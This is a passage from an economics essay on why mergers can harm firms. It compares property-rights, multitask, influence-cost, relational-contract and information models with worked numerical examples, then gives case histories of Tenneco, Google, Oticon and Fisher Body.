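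The chef would also learn if he owned the yacht. But suppose the skipper can also make an investment that costs 100 and adds 240, such as studying the local islands to plan better routes. If the chef owned the yacht, the skipper would have to share the gain with two people and would not invest. Both would invest only if the tycoon owned the yacht, although he invests nothing himself. Ownership should therefore sometimes go to the person the others cannot do without.

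Hart and Moore use the same reasoning to decide which assets should have the same owner. Suppose the chef owns the galley and the skipper owns the hull, and neither asset is any use without the other. Suppose also that other customers can now hire the yacht. Giving the hull to the chef strengthens his incentive to invest. The skipper loses nothing, because he already needed the chef's consent, and the tycoon now bargains with one owner instead of two. Integration has a drawback only when the person who gives up an asset could have used it without the other asset.

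Assets that have nothing to do with each other should have separate owners. If the chef bought a hotel unconnected with the yacht, the hotel's manager would have to share the return on his work with someone who added nothing to it. Hart and Moore suggest that a growing firm therefore gains when it acquires assets that depend on one another and loses when it takes in managers whose work is independent. This would explain why the owner of a coastal oil well should not also own ships that can serve any well, which hold-up alone could not explain.

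A pipeline that serves several refineries falls between these cases. If the refineries' investments matter and the pipeline operator's do not, Hart and Moore find that the refineries should share control by majority vote, with more votes for those that invest more. This roughly matches the joint companies that Klein, Crawford and Alchian described, in which each owner's share is based on its use of the pipeline.

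A merger also benefits the buyer's workers, because one owner now controls both firms' assets. The acquired firm's workers may lose, since they need the new owner's consent and may still depend on their old boss's skills, unless he is easy to replace. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) applies this kind of model to firms that use AI.

The results depend on how people divide the gains. Hart and Moore use the *Shapley value*, which gives each person the average of what he adds to a group when people join one at a time, taken over every possible order of joining. They also assume that an investment brings in more when more people and assets are available to the investor. Together these assumptions imply that everyone invests too little, so ownership should always be assigned to strengthen incentives. Hart and Moore admit that this advice could be reversed if some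 people invested too much, because hold-up would then help by discouraging the excess.

### Who owns an insurance agent's clients

Grossman and Hart tested their ideas on American insurance companies. Some companies sell through agents who own their client lists, while others own the lists themselves. Only agents who own the list can move a client to another insurer or keep their clients when they leave.

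A good agent finds each client a suitable policy and handles claims quickly, so the client is more likely to renew. The insurance company cannot measure this work directly, so it rewards the agent with high commissions on renewals. But the company may later raise its prices or cut its services. If it owns the client list, the clients leave and the agent loses the renewals he worked for. If the agent owns the list, he can take the clients to a better insurer. The company then has less reason to spend on advertising and training, because the agent may take the clients it helped to find.

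Agents should therefore own the list where renewal is uncertain and depends on their work. Property and casualty insurance, which mostly runs for short periods, fits this description better than life insurance. Agents who owned their lists produced about 65 per cent of the premiums in property and casualty insurance and about 12 per cent in life insurance. Within life insurance, 46 per cent of agents said they frequently placed policies lasting a few years with companies that use independent brokers, compared with 19 per cent for policies that last a lifetime.

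The economist Howard Marvel offered another explanation in 1982. An insurer that advertises heavily needs to stop agents from moving the customers it attracts to a cheaper company that does not advertise. Grossman and Hart reply that a customer won over by one company's policy would not switch so easily, and that Marvel does not explain the difference between life and property insurance. The figures are suggestive evidence for Grossman and Hart's account, but they compare products that differ in other ways too, and they do not measure how much anyone invested. Grossman and Hart also applied their model to the industry with what they call "considerable latitude".

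### Assets or authority

Some economists reject the definition on which the model rests. Crémer describes two cases that Michael Riordan used to challenge it in 1990. In one, a firm buys the materials and acquires specific rights to direct the workers and machines that turn them into parts, but the supplier still owns the machines. In the other, a firm buys finished parts but leases the supplier a specialised machine. Under Grossman and Hart's definition, the first case is separation and the second is integration. Riordan would classify them the other way round because he thinks a firm extends as far as its control over management and accounts. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argued the same year that central authority, rather than asset ownership, distinguishes a firm from a market.

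Hart and Moore believe that authority comes from owning assets. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had earlier argued that dismissing an employee differs little from no longer buying from a grocer, since in both cases one person stops dealing with another. Hart and Moore reply that the manager of a grocery store pays more attention to the store's owner than to a customer, because the owner controls the place where the manager expects to earn a living. They find it unclear what a boss without any assets would have authority over. Grossman and Hart acknowledge that the client of a lawyer who works alone would gain little control by buying the law firm.

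This answers the point about authority better than the point about information. If a buyer can see a supplier's accounts only by owning it, integration also changes what the parties know, and Riordan's explanation of weak incentives can apply even to a business with hardly any machinery. Grossman and Hart assume that integration does not change what the parties know, but they allow that the right to audit may sometimes be a residual right, in which case their theory could include it. In Crémer's view, several of these explanations can be true at once.

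### Could the parties write a better contract?

A more basic objection is that contracts in the model are incomplete because managers cannot describe in advance how they will use their assets, yet the same managers can predict what each arrangement will be worth to them. Grossman and Hart reply that a manager may know that he will need some special service, and roughly what it will be worth, without being able to describe the service that each of many possible situations would require.

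In 1999 Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that people who can foresee that much can write a contract that makes up for the missing descriptions. The contract can make payments depend on what the parties report once they know the facts, so it need not describe the service.

The plant example shows how this might work. The contract could require the supplier and the buyer each to report both investments in a sealed letter. If the letters agree, the supplier receives 2*i* and the buyer receives *j*. If they differ, both pay a large fine to a stranger. A supplier who expects the buyer to tell the truth does best to tell the truth too. Each then receives the full value of his own investment, so they invest 2 and 1 and reach the best possible surplus of 2.5, whoever owns the plant. (The two letters could also agree on a false figure, and economists have designed more elaborate schemes to prevent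 this.)

Hart and Moore replied in the same year that such contracts fail if the parties can renegotiate. Suppose the supplier reports a higher investment than he made, so that the letters differ and both sides owe money to a stranger. Both would rather tear up the contract and share what they save, and a court will normally enforce the new agreement. The supplier knows this in advance, so the fine does not deter him, and the two bargain as they would have without it. In a footnote to their 1990 article, Hart and Moore had already argued that reporting schemes have limited value when either side can threaten not to trade.

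If Maskin and Tirole are right, a merged firm could sign a contract that gave every manager the full value of his investment, and merging would again do no harm. The dispute therefore depends on whether two people can prevent themselves from changing a contract when both want to. Hart and Moore's reply is convincing for ordinary firms and courts, but less so for parties that can make a fine impossible to cancel. Even without such a fine, contracts simpler than the sealed letters might partly protect managers' incentive to invest. For example, one party might have the option to buy the plant later at a fixed price. Hart and Moore leave out such options for simplicity and believe that their results would be much the same with them, but they do not prove it.

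### Companies whose managers own nothing

The model fits a business whose owner runs it. It assumes that each manager receives his firm's full return, which Grossman and Hart call "extreme" and which is far from true of a company with thousands of shareholders. The managers of such a company do not own its plant, so they cannot withhold it when talks fail. They still do not own it after another company buys theirs, so the merger does not weaken their outside option.

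The yacht example suggests that such a merger may even be beneficial in the model. Shareholders who take no part in the business resemble a skipper who owns the yacht but is easy to replace. If they control the assets, the chef must share the gains with both them and the tycoon, and expects to get 80. If the tycoon buys them out, the chef expects 120. When the two businesses are unrelated, replacing one group of distant shareholders with another changes nothing, so even a trivial saving would justify the purchase. The model therefore leaves Williamson's question about companies with many shareholders unanswered.

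The model leaves out how firms raise money, which is part of the difficulty. Grossman and Hart note that a manager who does not want to bear all the risk of a project may have to give outside investors some control, because they would otherwise fear that he would keep the returns. That would explain why shareholders have control, but not why one group of them should keep it when another company offers to buy them out. Hart and Moore also say that their model cannot explain why owners delegate control or why firms have layers of managers. In their model the employer never gives an order, because each employee works out what the employer would want.

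## Models of incentives, lobbying, promises and lost information inside firms

The property-rights models cannot explain why a merger would harm a company whose managers own nothing. Other models of the firm are based on pay, lobbying, promises or information, and several of them apply to such managers too.

### Pay for a job with several parts

Critics of paying teachers according to test scores object that teachers will neglect whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity and clear writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, turned this objection into a general model of pay. A worker in the model divides his time among several tasks. He doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours, but beyond that he finds each extra hour harder than the last. He divides his time as his employer asks unless one task pays him better than the others, in which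 case he moves his time to that task.

Suppose a worker runs a machine and will work 45 hours a week without extra reward. Spending *x* hours on production gives output worth 60√*x*, and spending *y* hours on upkeep adds 30√*y* to the value of the machine. The best division is 36 hours of production and 9 of upkeep, which yields 360 + 90 = 450. The firm can count the output, but nobody can measure what the upkeep adds. The table shows how he divides his time, with the total fixed at 45 hours.

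| Owner of the machine | Share of output the worker keeps | Hours on production | Hours on upkeep | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | None | 36 | 9 | 450 |
| Firm | A small share | 45 | 0 | 402 |
| Worker | None | 0 | 45 | 201 |
| Worker | Half | 22.5 | 22.5 | 427 |
| Worker | All | 36 | 9 | 450 |

If the firm owns the machine, even a small commission on output leads the worker to spend no time on upkeep. A large commission would also make him work longer, but if he tires too quickly for the extra work to make up for the lost upkeep, the firm does best to pay a fixed wage, even though it can measure output perfectly. If the worker owns the machine, he spends too much time on upkeep unless he also earns a large commission on output.

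Only a worker who owns the machine and keeps all his output has a reason to work a 46th hour, which would produce about 5. But he also bears the risk of a bad month or a fall in the machine's price. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the worker should own the machine if he doesn't mind risk much, its value is fairly predictable, and the firm can measure his output accurately. Otherwise he should be an employee on a fixed wage.

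This explains why a firm cannot buy the machine and go on paying the worker as before. The firm now owns any change in the machine's value and can't pass it on to the worker, because nobody can measure it. If his output pay stays high, he neglects the machine, as Williamson's manager neglected the overhaul. If the firm cuts his output pay, he stops working the extra hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom reach this result without relying on specific investment, and they assume that courts enforce every contract on anything the parties can measure.

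The firm can avoid this problem if it can split the job, for example by hiring a mechanic on a fixed wage to look after the machine and paying the operator by the piece. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a firm with two identical workers should give one the easily measured tasks and the other the hard-to-measure ones. Splitting the job doesn't work when the same person inevitably does both, as when a worker saves time by being careless. It also matters who owned the machine before the merger. A manager who was already on a salary had no claim on the machine's value, so this model, too, gives no reason for two companies with salaried managers to stay separate.

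### Freedom and pay

An employer can also get more work from someone by forbidding other activities. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that banning an activity is easier than limiting the time spent on it, as with private telephone calls in an office.

Suppose an hour of a worker's time is worth 10 to the firm, and *t* hours a week on a private sideline are worth 16*t* − 2*t*² to him. If the firm pays him 8 for each hour of work, he gives the sideline 2 hours, because any further time on it would earn him less than 8 an hour. The sideline then earns him 24 and costs the firm 20 in lost work, so both can gain if the firm allows it and pays him a lower basic salary. If his work is hard to measure and the firm pays only 2 an hour for results, he gives the sideline 3.5 hours. It then earns him 31.5 and costs the firm 35, so the firm should ban it.

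Strong performance pay therefore goes with freedom, and weak performance pay with strict rules. On this view, bureaucratic rules are a sensible response to work that is hard to measure, so they are weak evidence of bad management. An owner who becomes a salaried division manager should expect to lose freedom as well as profit.

Fast-food chains fit the pattern. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee, who runs the restaurant as his own business, paid the chain at most 10 per cent of sales. Managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit reward for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite research by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein on makers of electronic components, some of which employed their own salespeople while others used independent agents.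 The best predictor that a firm would employ its salespeople was difficulty in measuring what each person sold. Most of the factors that the hold-up theory would emphasise, such as special training, made no significant difference. The firms chose these arrangements themselves, so some unmeasured feature of their markets could explain both the choice and the difficulty of measurement.

### Why headquarters reads the reports

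In *Bargaining costs, influence costs, and the organization of economic activity*, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) describe two kinds of influence cost, the costs of lobbying inside a firm. People spend time and ingenuity trying to sway decisions in their own favour, and headquarters makes worse decisions, either because the lobbying works or because of the steps headquarters takes to prevent it. Milgrom and Roberts write that the obvious remedy is to "simply have decision makers ignore attempts at influence."

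To see why this remedy fails, suppose two division managers both want the one new plant their firm will build. Winning it would be worth 100 to either of them in pay and prospects. Each can put effort into reports and presentations, and his chance of winning equals his share of the total effort. A manager who spends effort worth *x* while his rival spends *y* expects a net gain of 100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*. If the rival spends 25, his best choice is also 25, so together they spend 50.

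Headquarters could announce that the older division will get the plant, whatever anyone says. Suppose the managers' reports argue for their own divisions but contain enough useful facts to improve the choice of site by 30. Ignoring the reports would lose that 30 but save 50 in effort, so the announcement is a good policy if the managers believe it. But once the reports are written, the effort has already been made and headquarters gains 30 by reading them, so managers who foresee this will keep writing them.

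Before a merger, neither manager can win the other firm's money, because nobody has the authority to move it. The merger gives someone that authority, so the managers have a reason to lobby. This explanation has an advantage over the property-rights models because it applies whether the managers own their businesses or draw salaries. It therefore offers an answer to Williamson's question about why one firm does not buy up all the companies owned by scattered shareholders.

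It is less clear that lobbying gets steadily worse as a firm grows. In the example, *n* managers competing for the same plant spend a total of 100(*n* − 1)/*n*, or 75 for four managers and 90 for ten. The waste rises with each new division but never exceeds the value of the plant. For lobbying to stop a firm from growing, the sums in dispute would have to grow as well, or the decisions would have to get worse. Reports can also be worth their cost, and headquarters would be right to invite them if they improved the choice of site by 60 instead of 30.

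Firms can protect themselves against lobbying with rules that are hard to bend, such as promotion by seniority or fixed budget shares. Powell (2013), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, credits Milgrom and Roberts with showing in 1988 that such rules can be the best choice, even though they look inefficient. He adds that complicated decisions may attract more lobbying. If so, some firms that score badly in management surveys may have good reasons for their rigid rules, which would explain part of the link researchers find between good management and good results.

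Selling a division is a more drastic protection, since its managers can then no longer ask for a share of the budget. Some lobbying remains, because firms that depend on each other also try to influence each other's decisions. But a separate firm's owner can still refuse a request for money, while a headquarters can't refuse a division by saying the money belongs to someone else.

### Promises that no court enforces

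Headquarters might still keep its word because it wants people to trust it next year. Economists call such a promise a *relational contract*. No court enforces it, and the parties keep it only because they would lose the future relationship by breaking it. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, worked out when such promises hold inside a firm and when they hold between firms.

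Suppose a supplier uses a machine to make one part each period. A good part is worth 20 to the buyer and a poor one 8, and any part would sell for 4 elsewhere. If the supplier puts in effort *e*, the chance of a good part is *e* and the effort costs him 9*e*². Buyer and supplier can both see whether a part is good, but neither can prove it in court. Whoever owns the machine also owns the part.

If the supplier owns the machine and the two bargain over each part, they split the gain from trading with each other, so the price is halfway between the part's value to the buyer and its value elsewhere. That price is 12 for a good part and 6 for a poor one, so the supplier earns 6 more for a good part and chooses *e* = 1/3. If the buyer owns the machine, he can take the part without paying, so a supplier who has been promised nothing makes no effort. For the best result, the supplier would have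 to earn 12 more for a good part, which is the full difference in value to the buyer between a good part and a poor one.

| Arrangement | Extra pay for a good part | Effort | Joint surplus per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, no promise | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Separate firms, no promise | 6 | 1/3 | 11 |
| Either, with a promise that both keep | 12 | 2/3 | 12 |

The promise is worth 12 − 11 = 1 in every period. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, that gain in every future period is worth 1/0.1 = 10 today. Baker and colleagues assume that after a broken promise the two never trust each other again and go back to the best arrangement that needs no trust, which here is trade between separate firms. Together they therefore have 10 to lose, so the promise holds only if the total temptation to break it is no greater than 10.

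If the buyer owns the machine, he already has the part when the bonus falls due. Refusing to pay saves him the whole 12, which is more than 10, so the supplier doesn't believe his promise. If the supplier owns the machine, the buyer can refuse to pay the promised price but must still bargain for the part. Say he promised 18 for a good part and 6 for a poor one. If he breaks his promise over a good part, he still pays 12 and saves only 6. That is less than 10, so the promise holds, and a fixed fee can divide the gain so that both want to continue.

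A smaller bonus would not help the employer in this example. He would be less tempted to break his promise, but the bonus would also produce less effort, so he would have less to lose by breaking it. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, no bonus works inside the firm. At 5 per cent, a gain of 1 per period is worth 20, and the bonus of 12 becomes believable. An employer who expects to sell the division soon, or who needs cash now, values the future less and so can credibly promise less.

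The model also proves Williamson's claim that headquarters cannot copy the market. Suppose the buyer purchases the machine and promises to pay the old prices, 12 and 6. If the supplier believes him, the supplier works as before and the surplus is 11. But they could also get 11 without any trust by going back to being separate firms, so they have nothing to lose if the buyer breaks his promise. Breaking it always saves him money, so the supplier expects him to break it.

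In this model, a fairly good market can even make a firm's promises worthless. If the two sides could never go back to trading as separate firms, a broken promise would leave them with 8 per period, 4 less than if it were kept. That loss is worth 40 today, which is more than the bonus of 12, so the firm would pay the bonus. The market therefore affects what the firm can promise, whereas Coase compared the cost of a transaction inside the firm with its cost on the market as if the two did not affect each other.

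Owning the supplier makes a buyer's promises easier to keep when the price elsewhere varies a great deal. An independent supplier is tempted to break a promise when other buyers would pay more, and the buyer is tempted when they would pay less. An employer owns the part whatever its price elsewhere, so these swings don't tempt him. Baker and colleagues show that an employer can keep a promise of the best possible bonus more easily than a buyer with an independent supplier can when the outside price varies by more than the difference in value between a good part and a poor one. This may explain why businesspeople so often say they buy a supplier to be sure of their supplies, a reason that had puzzled economists.

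Foss was nevertheless right to question Williamson's word "impossible". *Bringing the Market Inside the Firm?* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) gives an example in which selective intervention works. The supplier has a task that is worth more to this buyer than to anyone else, so bargaining on the market rewards it too little. If both sides care enough about the future, a buyer who owns the asset can promise a bonus that does better than both the market and employment without promises. The buyer has a reason to keep the promise because breaking it would forfeit the gain over the market. A headquarters that only wanted to leave its division alone would have no such gain to lose.

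The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that trust, once broken, never returns. If the buyer and supplier could repair it, they would have less to lose by breaking a promise, and fewer promises would hold. The model also has only one buyer and one supplier. A headquarters with twenty divisions might lose the trust of all of them by cheating one, which would let a large firm credibly promise more than a small one. Unlike the models of Grossman, Hart and Moore, this one at least yields a prediction that researchers can check in payroll records. In otherwise similar markets, bonuses that no court enforces should be larger for independent contractors than for employees.

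### An owner who knows less

An owner finds it hard to keep a promise of a reward because he would like to save the money, and he can find it hard to carry out a threat because he would regret it. The well-informed owner in Crémer's 1995 model has this second problem, and an example shows when he would do better to know less.

Suppose that half of managers are able and half are poor, and that each knows which he is. An able manager succeeds 90 per cent of the time if he works hard and 50 per cent if he doesn't. A poor manager succeeds 10 per cent of the time whatever he does. Hard work costs the able manager 5, and keeping his job for another year is worth 20 to him. Next year, an able manager is worth 10 more to the owner than a replacement, and a poor one is worth 10 less.

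A distant owner sees only the results. If able managers work hard, nine out of ten managers who fail are bad at the job, so the owner replaces anyone who fails and never regrets it. Working hard raises an able manager's chance of keeping his job by 40 percentage points, which is worth 8 to him. That is more than the 5 he gives up by making the effort, so he works hard.

An owner who can see inside the business keeps an able manager even after a failure, so the manager doesn't work hard. The owner's knowledge also stops him from dismissing able managers who had bad luck or keeping poor ones who had good luck, which in the example is worth 1 to him on average. But able managers, who are half of the total, now succeed 40 percentage points less often, so he loses on average 20 per cent of the value of a success. If a success is worth more than 5, he would rather know less.

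The owner could try to stay ignorant by never opening the division's files. But after a failure there is a one-in-ten chance that the manager is able, and finding this out would gain the owner 10, so he will look whenever looking costs less than 1. Selling the division removes his access to the files. The model implies that cheaper inspection weakens a firm's threats, whereas one would expect better information to strengthen them. Owners who find inspection expensive can keep a promise not to look, so a merger does not weaken their threats.

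The argument depends on the reward being a job or a contract that the owner will renew. If a court could enforce a payment for success, the owner could give the manager a reason to work no matter how much the owner knew about him. The argument also assumes that failure is a decent sign of low ability. Where luck decides most results, a distant owner learns little from a failure and so has no good reason to dismiss the manager for it.

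### Orders that pass through many layers

The oldest and simplest of these explanations is Williamson's 1967 account of how orders get distorted as they pass down through layers of managers. If each layer carries out 90 per cent of what the one above it intended, 81 per cent of the original intention is left after two layers and about 59 per cent after five.

This loss can limit a firm's size. Suppose each manager directs seven people, and a worker produces 100 if he does exactly what the top intended, but each layer of management reduces his output by a tenth. He costs the firm 70, including his share of the managers' pay. With three layers, the firm has 7³ = 343 workers, who each produce 72.9, so it makes a small profit on each. A fourth layer would cut output per worker to 65.6, which is less than he costs, so the firm stops at three.

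The result is extremely sensitive to the loss at each layer. If each layer carried out 95 per cent instead of 90, the firm could profitably run six layers and employ 117,649 people, 343 times as many as before. Firms do not grow that much whenever telephones or filing systems improve, so other limits must usually stop them first. The arithmetic also assumes that nobody corrects mistakes, but a manager can visit the factory floor or read the accounts without going through the layers in between. If such checks caught half the mistakes at each layer, about 77 per cent of what the top manager intended would still be carried out after five layers.

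Williamson gave up loss of control as an explanation because headquarters could leave its divisions alone, but the other models weaken that objection. Headquarters will want to intervene when it reads the lobbyists' reports or learns that a manager has failed through bad luck, and its orders must then pass through the layers of management. If it cannot hold back, the merger leads to a loss of control, in addition to any harm from lobbying or broken promises.

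### What each limit depends on

Gibbons (2004), in *Four Formal(izable) Theories of the Firm?*, says that any theory of the firm must define integration and show that it has a drawback as well as a benefit. He points out that economists who study competition in an industry usually define integration as putting all decisions under one owner. They include no drawback, so their theory implies one gigantic firm unless competition law prevents it.

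Gibbons compares four theories. The *rent-seeking* theory is the hold-up argument of Williamson and of Klein, Crawford and Alchian, and the *property-rights* theory is that of Grossman, Hart and Moore. Williamson's waste comes from haggling after the investments, while Grossman and Hart's comes from the investments themselves, so Gibbons rejects the common claim that they only put Williamson's argument into mathematics. His name for Holmstrom and Milgrom's approach, which they developed further in 1994, is the *incentive-system* theory. In the *adaptation* theory, which goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, authority is useful because it lets a firm respond to events nobody foresaw.

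The rent-seeking theory fails Gibbons's test as it stands because it does not describe what happens inside the merged firm. Models of lobbying partly fill that gap by showing that a merger may only move the haggling inside the firm. The property-rights theory passes, and Gibbons sums up its lesson as gaining control means losing initiative.

A theory can pass this test and still describe real companies poorly. Tadelis and Williamson (2011), in *Theories of Firm and Market Organization*, complain that the formal models are hard to test and do not scale up from two people to a company with many stages of production. They quote Holmstrom's own remark that there "really are no firms" in such models, only entrepreneurs who stand in for them. They are defending Williamson's approach against its rivals, and they admit that nobody has yet fully formalized it. But their complaint applies to the examples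 above, most of which have one owner and one or two managers. These examples show how a merger can do harm, but not how fast the harm grows as a firm adds divisions.

Most of the mechanisms require people with conflicting interests. Most also require a headquarters that cannot make binding commitments, though the multitask model does not, because it assumes that courts enforce every contract they can. The limits that could apply to AI agents depend on which of these conditions would also hold for them.

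| Mechanism | Conflicting interests | Weak commitment | Limited information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several tasks | Yes | No | Nobody can measure some of the work |
| Lobbying | Yes | Headquarters cannot ignore useful reports | Managers know things headquarters does not |
| Unenforced promises | Yes | The owner gains by not paying | Courts cannot judge quality |
| Informed owner | Yes | The owner cannot ignore what he knows | The owner cannot reward effort directly |
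| Layers of managers | Not necessarily | Headquarters cannot leave its divisions alone | Orders lose content on the way down |

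## Case reports of firms that tried to keep units independent

A model can show how a merger might do harm, but to learn whether real headquarters behave as modelled, researchers have to compare what a company promised its units with what it then did. One company's history can show that a mechanism operates and in what order things happened, but not how common the mechanism is, and it rarely shows how the same unit would have done under a separate owner. Published cases probably also lean towards failure, since journalists and academics have little to write about when a parent leaves its subsidiary alone.

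### Tenneco and the oil explorers

Late in 1980 the American conglomerate Tenneco bought Houston Oil and Minerals. According to Williamson, Tenneco had almost 100,000 employees and annual sales of more than $15 billion. Houston Oil had 1,200 employees, sales of $383 million and a reputation for aggressive exploration. Tenneco wanted to keep the people who knew how to find oil, so it offered them salaries, bonuses and benefits that its other employees did not get. It also agreed to run Houston Oil as an independent subsidiary.

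By October 1981, 34 per cent of Houston Oil's managers had left, along with 25 per cent of its explorers and 19 per cent of its production staff, and Tenneco could no longer maintain Houston Oil as a distinct unit. Those who left had complained that the company took too long to settle the special pay package. Tenneco's vice president for administration said the company had to "ensure internal equity" and apply one standard of pay to everyone. Independent oil producers were offering stock options, production bonuses and royalties on any oil a person discovered. Williamson considers these offers the main reason for the departures.

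Tenneco broke its promise without falsifying any accounts. Suppose the special package was worth $10,000 a year to each person. It would cost $12 million a year for 1,200 people, but about $1 billion if all of Tenneco's employees demanded and received the same. Before the merger, Tenneco's other employees had no claim to what a geologist at Houston Oil earned. Once they had the same employer, the exception became hard to defend. This fits Williamson's point that large differences in pay cause resentment inside a firm. It also resembles the lobbying model, although the vice president may have been anticipating complaints that nobody had yet made.

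Williamson gives no figures for how many people left independent oil companies in the same year. Rivals were bidding for explorers, so Houston Oil would have lost some of them even if it had stayed independent, though it could have offered them royalties, which the large oil companies were unwilling or unable to do. His account also rests on a single article from 1982. Tenneco later left the oil business altogether, and the Los Angeles Times' *Tenneco to Sell Oil Interests for $7.3 Billion* reported the sale in 1988. By then Houston Oil had long ceased to be a separate unit, so the sale is little evidence about the original purchase.

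Some large companies avoided the problem by buying only part of a firm. In 1984 General Motors bought 11 per cent of the software company Teknowledge and said that buying it outright would "kill the goose that laid the golden egg". Ramtek, a maker of computer equipment, put $2 million into a small graphics company instead of developing the technology itself. Williamson cites a *Business Week* report that counted 140 such arrangements in 1983, up from 30 in 1980. A company with a minority stake usually cannot give orders, so it does not have to promise restraint, but it also gives up the chance to step in when that would help.

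### Google's autonomous units

In December 2010 Google tried to let units "run like independent startups with almost no approvals needed from HQ", according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Klein. Google would supply lawyers, office space and travel arrangements, and leave everything else to the units. This arrangement closely resembles the one in the original puzzle of selective intervention.

People inside Google doubted that it would work. In the view of TechCrunch's reporter, the buyer promises that nothing will change, and for a while nothing does, but then personnel rules, office politics and endless meetings arrive, because a big company needs certain processes to run. Scott Masten, an economist who has written about Williamson's argument, commented "This time will be different. We promise." under Klein's post.

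Klein wrote in the month of the announcement, so his post is evidence of what people expected, not of how the units fared. In the effort model, however, expectations alone are enough to reduce effort. If the insiders' doubts were widespread, Google would have lost some effort from the first day. Klein does not report how many insiders shared them, and he mentions nothing that would have stopped Google from bringing the approvals back.

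### Oticon's internal market

The Danish hearing-aid maker Oticon went further than Google, and its case is much better documented. Its chief executive, Lars Kolind, wanted to create something like a market among employees who had always worked for Oticon, rather than among units it had bought. Foss (2001), in *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids*, reconstructed what happened from earlier studies, press reports and interviews with Kolind and the company's personnel manager.

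Oticon's share of the world market fell from 15 per cent in 1979 to 7 per cent in 1987. Kolind took over in 1988, cut costs, and in August 1991 replaced the departments at headquarters with projects. Employees had no fixed desks and moved their papers around on trolleys. Any employee could propose a project, and anyone could join as many projects as would take them. Project leaders competed for staff and negotiated pay with them. Kolind called the result the "spaghetti organisation".

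A committee of Kolind and three other managers still had to approve each project, and reviewed it every three months. A project had to fit Oticon's business and show a positive return over three years at a discount rate of 30 per cent. If all the spending came at the start, a project that cost 100 would have to bring in about 55 a year for three years.

At first the new system seemed to be a great success. Employees revived projects that the departments had shelved, including hearing aids worn inside the ear, and products took half as long to develop. By 1993 half of Oticon's sales came from products launched that year or in the previous two.

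| | 1990 | 1991 | 1993 | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (million kroner) | 455 | 477 | 661 | 940 | 1,413 | 1,884 |
| Profit margin (%) | 3.7 | 1.8 | 13.1 | 12.4 | 13.8 | 17.9 |
| Return on equity (%) | 9.4 | −1.5 | 37.0 | 25.9 | 30.6 | 53.8 |

The committee often halted projects it had approved, or moved their staff, because new technology had overtaken an idea or because committee members had come to think it was bad. Employees had heard a great deal about freedom and grew frustrated. In 1995 they voiced their anger at a meeting announced as "Take shots at top management!" From 1996 Oticon put the projects under three business teams and set up a central unit, the Competence Center, which appointed the project leaders and limited their say over pay.

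Foss considers several other reasons for the retreat. About 70 projects were running at a time, but the committee kept track of only the 10 to 20 largest. People signed up for more work than they had time for, and project leaders lured staff from one another's projects. Foss accepts that this caused serious trouble, but he thinks better routines could have solved it without reorganising. Project groups also lobbied committee members for priority, and some kept useful knowledge from rivals. He concludes that the interventions, which damaged people's motivation, were most likely the decisive cause.

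Kolind had never promised not to intervene, though employees inferred such a promise from his talk of a free market. The case therefore differs from the unpaid bonus in the model by Baker, Gibbons and Murphy. It is closer to Crémer's well-informed owner, since a committee that reviewed every project each quarter would find it hard to ignore what it learned. Kolind believed that the committee often knew better than a project's members whether the project could succeed, and that a flexible company had to act on such knowledge.

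Foss argues that Oticon's flat structure made interference from the top worse. In a company with many layers, the people at the top know less about each project and so have less reason to interfere. If they do interfere, they also overrule all the managers in between. The argument suggests that hierarchy doesn't always lead to more interference, though it rests on one company.

The financial figures do not show how much the interventions harmed Oticon. Revenue nearly doubled between 1991 and 1995, while the committee was stopping projects, and return on equity was higher in 1999 than in any earlier year in the table. Foss notes that most of the later products were offshoots of DigiFocus, a digital hearing aid from 1996, so the company may have become less inventive as it became more profitable. Kolind was also spending more time on companies that Oticon had acquired. Any of these changes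 could have affected the results.

*Untangling spaghetti*, a teaching case from the Swiss business school IMD, gives a different history, in which the bottom-up approach brought growth for almost two decades, until the company's size made it fragmented and expensive. The failure of a costly new product and the arrival of a new president then led to a redesign. The two accounts may partly describe different things, because Foss calls the 1996 change a partial retreat and says employees kept considerable freedom. But if the approach lasted that long, frustration with the committee cannot have been as decisive as he suggests.

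By 2000, Oticon had a stated policy of completing the projects it approved, and it rarely stopped one. Managers said they examined ideas more carefully before approving them and did not want to discourage staff by overruling them afterward. But managers had also taken over much of the choice of projects, so employees gave up some of their initiative in return for more certainty that approved projects would continue.

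### Fisher Body's five years of protection

Economists know the history of General Motors and its supplier Fisher Body mainly as the standard example of hold-up. Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, went back to court exhibits, company minutes and private letters, and found instead that Fisher Body kept its independence after selling a majority of its shares to General Motors.

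Six brothers ran Fisher Body, the largest American maker of car bodies. In 1919 General Motors bought 60 per cent of its shares for $27.6 million, because it feared losing its most important supplier. The brothers were unsure how the partnership would work out, so the agreement protected them for five years:

- General Motors placed its shares in a trust with four trustees, two from each side, who could act only if all four agreed.
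- Each side named seven of the fourteen directors.
- The brothers and their fellow investors named five of the seven members of the committee that ran operations, while General Motors named three of the five on the finance committee.
- Fisher Body could go on working for other carmakers.
- The brothers received 5 per cent of the profits on top of their salaries, and all of them could leave in 1924.

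Coase concludes that Fisher Body could operate essentially as an independent firm. The agreement took away the votes General Motors would have needed to overrule the Fisher brothers, so they did not have to trust its good intentions.

In Grossman and Hart's terms, General Motors had bought most of the profits but few of the residual control rights, so this case is not a counterexample to the claim that an owner cannot commit to restraint.

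Leaving Fisher Body alone also caused problems for General Motors. The Fisher brothers made good bodies efficiently but gave General Motors' needs less attention than it wanted, so it drew them into its own management. Fred, the eldest, became a director in 1921 and joined the executive committee in 1922, and Lawrence became head of Cadillac in 1925. In 1926 General Motors exchanged its own shares for the 40 per cent of Fisher Body it did not yet own, ending the arrangement after seven years. A company bought outright and left alone for decades would be stronger evidence that autonomy can last.

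### The story that economists told instead

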